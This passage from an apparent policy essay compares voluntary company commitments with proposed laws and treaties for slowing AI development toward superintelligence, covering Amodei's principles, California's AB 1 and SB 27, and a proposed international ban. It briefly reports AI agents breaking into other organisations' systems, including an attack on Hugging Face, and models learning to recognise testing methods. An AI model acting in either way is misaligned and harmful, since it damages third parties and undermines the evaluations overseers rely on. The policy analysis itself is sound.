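The outcome matters more for superintelligence than the size of any fine. Under one of the Act's introductory clauses, a model does not count as being on the market if a company uses it only for internal processes that don't affect anyone's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. If the lawyers are right about research as well, a developer could build a system far more capable than its commercial models and have few duties under the Act until it wanted to sell access. Even on the Commission's broadest reading, the Act requires developers to manage risk but sets no maximum level of capability.

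### Amodei's five principles

Amodei has argued for stricter laws as AI has advanced. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explained that Anthropic had at first supported only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and rules written too early might have missed them. He thought that time had passed, and he called for a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, with mandatory testing of large models and government power to block their deployment. He added that stricter measures might be necessary if AI one day came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft.

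By November he had moved part of the way there. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he now wants legislation to do:

- require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or deploys one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, with a power to block releases, internal deployments and training
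- give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees at every frontier company
- set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement
- moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry

The June proposal would have let a government stop a company from deploying a model. The November proposal would let it stop the company from building the model, which is the power needed to limit superintelligence. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined administrative process, so that they can't block models arbitrarily or in secret.

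The last two principles would limit capability directly, but they are the least specific. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period before companies can use a significantly better model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is already trying out a 14-day version. He doesn't say how long a legal waiting period should last or how fast is too fast for the industry, so a legislature that adopted his principles would still have to choose the numbers.

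Amodei also argues for law because, even if Anthropic and most of its rivals operate safely, "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public. This amounts to conceding that Anthropic's promises can't solve the problem, even if it keeps all of them.

### California's proposals to slow development

A week later, on 7 December, California legislators introduced bills that would turn parts of this programme into law. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one of them, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lower the compute threshold for frontier models from 10^26 operations to 10^25. The lower threshold would close a serious gap, since most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26.

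SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the first of these measures that would directly slow AI development. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) explains the bill's two main mechanisms, which would both start on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they are also its most detailed critics so far.

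The first mechanism caps the share of a company's computing power that it may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank. If a company now uses 60% and the cap is 30%, its research computing would fall by half at first. But if the company doubled its total computing power the following year, its research computing would return to its original level. The cap therefore has to keep falling to do more than delay a fast-growing company.

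The second mechanism is a waiting period like Anthropic's, during which a company could test a new model, sell it and use it for safety work, but not use it to improve later models. The wait would have little effect at ordinary speeds and a large one if progress became dangerously fast, which makes sense for a limit on recursive self-improvement. Suppose each generation of models does the research for the next. If that research takes 90 days, a 14-day wait adds about a sixth to the time. If AI has cut the research to ten days, the same wait makes each generation take more than twice as long.

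From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or require developers to use a minimum amount of computing power for safety. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and on how they divide their computing power.

Lifland and colleagues think the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so. They worry most about models trained with less than 10^25 operations, which both mechanisms exempt. Better methods let a new small model outperform an older large one, so a company could do its research with small models and avoid the wait. The company could also let a start-up do the research with its newest model and then find a way to get the results back.

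The bill also requires independent verification of the monthly reports only from October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. Companies could choose how to measure their computing power, which would give them some control over the figures they report. If a developer expected superintelligence within those 18 months, its obligation would be legally binding but about as easy to check during that time as a voluntary promise.

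The penalties could be much stronger than SB 53's. A court could fine a company up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each day of each violation. The bill leaves this percentage blank as well. If it were 1%, fines based on revenue for a 100-day violation could reach a full year's revenue, but at 0.01% they could reach only 1% of a year's revenue.

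Staff at the companies have responded warmly. Mowshowitz records that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both bills and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as Roon, likes AB 1 but is uneasy about capping a share of computing power. The companies' own positions will be more informative once legislators fill in the missing details. Endorsing a waiting period commits a developer to almost nothing while nobody knows whether it means two weeks or six months.

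California legislators have also proposed a stricter measure. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that one package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Mowshowitz describes SB 11 as "an outright moratorium." He endorses SB 27 as a risk worth taking but expects only AB 1 to pass in roughly its present form.

### A prohibition and a treaty

Some people want to ban superintelligence rather than slow progress toward it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

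The condition resembles OpenAI's sentence about never building superintelligence at the cost of human control, but scientists and the public, rather than the developer, decide whether it is met. This makes the ban hard to lift, because scientists may never agree about a technology that nobody has been allowed to build. Supporters would say that a ban should be hard to lift when a mistake could be irreversible. The statement has no more legal force than a company's essay.

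In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would put such a ban into effect. Led by the United States and China, countries would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor smaller ones, gather AI chips in facilities that inspectors could check, and restrict research that would make the limit obsolete. The limit is a hundredth of SB 53's threshold, so the treaty would stop the training of models like those companies already sell.

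The treaty would do the most to make a limit dependable, because a country that controls the chips can prevent a breach instead of punishing it afterwards. It would also require the most from countries, which would have to give up real benefits from AI, accept foreign inspectors in their data centres, and tell scientists not to pursue certain ideas. OpenAI's leaders objected to a similar scheme in 2023, saying it would need something like a global surveillance regime. That objection is weaker if inspectors only have to watch a limited number of large data centres, but better methods will keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous system needs.

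The table runs from the softest of these arrangements to the hardest.

| Arrangement | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Cost of a breach | Does it limit capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | The company | Nobody | Lost trust | Only if the company chose to |
| Anthropic's trust and founders' share | The company, by amendment | The trust and founders | Directors may lose their seats | No |
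| OpenAI's undertakings | OpenAI, after giving notice | Two attorneys general | A lawsuit | No, but a committee can halt a release |
| Laws on false statements | Legislators and courts | Regulators, states, investors | Court orders, penalties, damages | No |
| SB 53 | Legislators; the company can rewrite its own framework | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Only if the framework does |
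| EU AI Act | EU legislators | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million; loss of market | No maximum, but can restrict a model |
| SB 27 (proposed) | Legislators; a state office can add limits | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or a share of worldwide revenue if that is more | Yes, it slows progress |
| Treaty (proposed) | Member countries | Member countries | For members to decide | Yes, it bans large training runs |

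No arrangement in force in December 2026 sets a maximum level of capability or limits how quickly a company may improve its models.

### The case for acting voluntarily

Companies can adopt limits within days. Anthropic's waiting period was already in place in November, while the earliest date in SB 27 is the following April. Even April is optimistic, because California laws normally take effect the January after they pass unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat them as urgent. Lifland and his colleagues, who forecast AI progress, all expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, a voluntary limit may be the only kind that takes effect in time.

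In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Bores, Gounardes and Didech, some of the strongest supporters of legislation, asked developers to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately because AI progress was likely to move faster than government. They said they did not see the agreement as a replacement for law.

Developers also know more than legislators about what is dangerous. SB 53's threshold is now out of date, and California needs a new bill to correct it, whereas a company could quickly correct its own. A legal limit based on pretraining loss could also become outdated.

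A bad law can also do lasting harm by forcing companies to spend money on paperwork instead of safety, or by locking in a testing method that models have learned to recognise. Amodei cites the old economic argument that regulators often lack the information they need to make complicated trade-offs. This argument led him to prefer transparency in 2024 and 2025, but he says it has weakened as the dangers have become clearer.

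### The case for law

A voluntary limit depends on the least willing developer agreeing to it, while a law applies without that developer's consent. A law also stays in force when a chief executive leaves or a company changes hands. Most importantly, it can keep a cautious company from falling behind less cautious rivals, because they must all follow the same rule.

Suppose two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Now suppose a developer that races faces an expected fine worth f, which accounts for the chance that nobody catches it.

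| Expected fine, f | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Race | Race | Both race |
| Between 1 and 2 | Hold back | Race | Depends on what each expects |
| More than 2 | Hold back | Hold back | Both hold back |

A fine of more than 2 solves the problem without any promises. A fine between 1 and 2 is too small, but it turns the game into a stag hunt, where a published limit can help by shaping what each developer expects the others to do. Voluntary statements and modest laws may therefore work better together than either does alone.

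OpenAI now accepts much of the case for binding rules. Lehane writes that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asks Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability. He wants them to apply only to the handful of frontier companies and to include shared standards for when development should slow or stop. In the same post, he endorses four California bills on independent assessors, auditors, child safety and synthetic DNA screening, but none of them would limit how capable OpenAI's models could become.

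Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in support of SB 27, blames competition. White quotes him as saying that companies know the danger but largely neglect basic safety practices because "nobody has the time" and none will risk falling behind. This is one man's account of an industry he has left, but it fits the record on smaller promises.

### Can the law itself be believed?

Governments have trouble keeping their commitments too. California's legislature passed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, 2025). Its successor, SB 53, became weaker as it went through the legislature. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, and narrowed some reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm.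 Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

Companies have also changed their accounts of their past positions. In August 2026, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law the company had opposed. Two weeks later, Lehane listed it among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", though he did say that the company had reconsidered some of the other bills because of recent jumps in capability. Companies are entitled to change their minds, and OpenAI moved towards stricter rules, but legislators deciding how much to trust its support for SB 27 should read both accounts.

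State AI laws are vulnerable to federal action. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing them. More than 30 California legislators from both parties protested, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), and the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports on a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years but has not yet been formally introduced. If Congress passed it with weaker requirements than California's, it could remove the only limits on pace just as they were due to take effect.

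Companies can challenge laws in court as well. xAI has sued to block a different California statute, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the company calls this forced speech and a seizure of trade secrets. A court that agreed might also doubt SB 53, which works mainly by making companies publish information. The forced-speech argument would apply less to a cap on research computing, which restricts conduct rather than speech.

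A national law would avoid conflict between the states, but it may not come soon. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed and that they were unlikely to get enough Republican votes to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

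Even a strong American law would not bind a developer in China. Amodei would combine it with export controls on chips, limits on Chinese access to data centres abroad and better protection of model weights. Those measures might preserve an American lead long enough to make slower development tolerable, but they would not bind developers outside the United States. Only an international agreement could do that, and it would take the longest to negotiate.

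Although these weaknesses could delay a legal limit or make it less strict, a company would still find it harder to escape than a promise. A governor can veto a bill and Congress can override a state law, but they have to do so in public, and the company that wants to cross the limit can't do either by itself.

### Do promises help or delay legislation?

Companies' promises have supplied much of the content of recent laws and bills. SB 53 enforces safety frameworks that developers invented. Embedded evaluators appeared in Amodei's essay in September and in AB 1 in December, and SB 27 contains a version of the waiting period that Anthropic is already trying. Lifland and colleagues had recommended such a wait in August, so the provision can't be credited to Anthropic alone. But legislators will find it easier to require something that a leading company already does, because opponents can't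 easily call it impossible.

Promises have also served as an argument against law. In August 2025 OpenAI urged California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Companies would then have met a legal duty by signing a voluntary agreement. California's legislators did not accept the proposal, and the governor signed SB 53 the following month. Nobody knows how many other bills never passed because legislators thought the industry was handling the problem.

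Incidents seem to have moved legislators more than promises have. Developers had been publishing frameworks for almost three years when their agents began breaking into other organisations' systems. Within five months of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had asked for a stricter law, California had sued it, and legislators had introduced a bill to slow AI development. Mowshowitz writes that even a year ago SB 27 would have been far outside what politicians would consider. The chemical and nuclear industries followed the same pattern after Bhopal and Three Mile Island.

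A promise best prepares the way for law when it produces evidence that legislators can use. Anthropic could publish how much research time it loses to its 14-day wait and what its safety staff learn during it, which would help California decide how long a legal waiting period should be. But Anthropic chose 14 days for an experiment, as a delay it could accept. If legislators fill the blank in SB 27 with the same number because a company has already shown that it can work under that limit, they will make the limit enforceable but no stricter.
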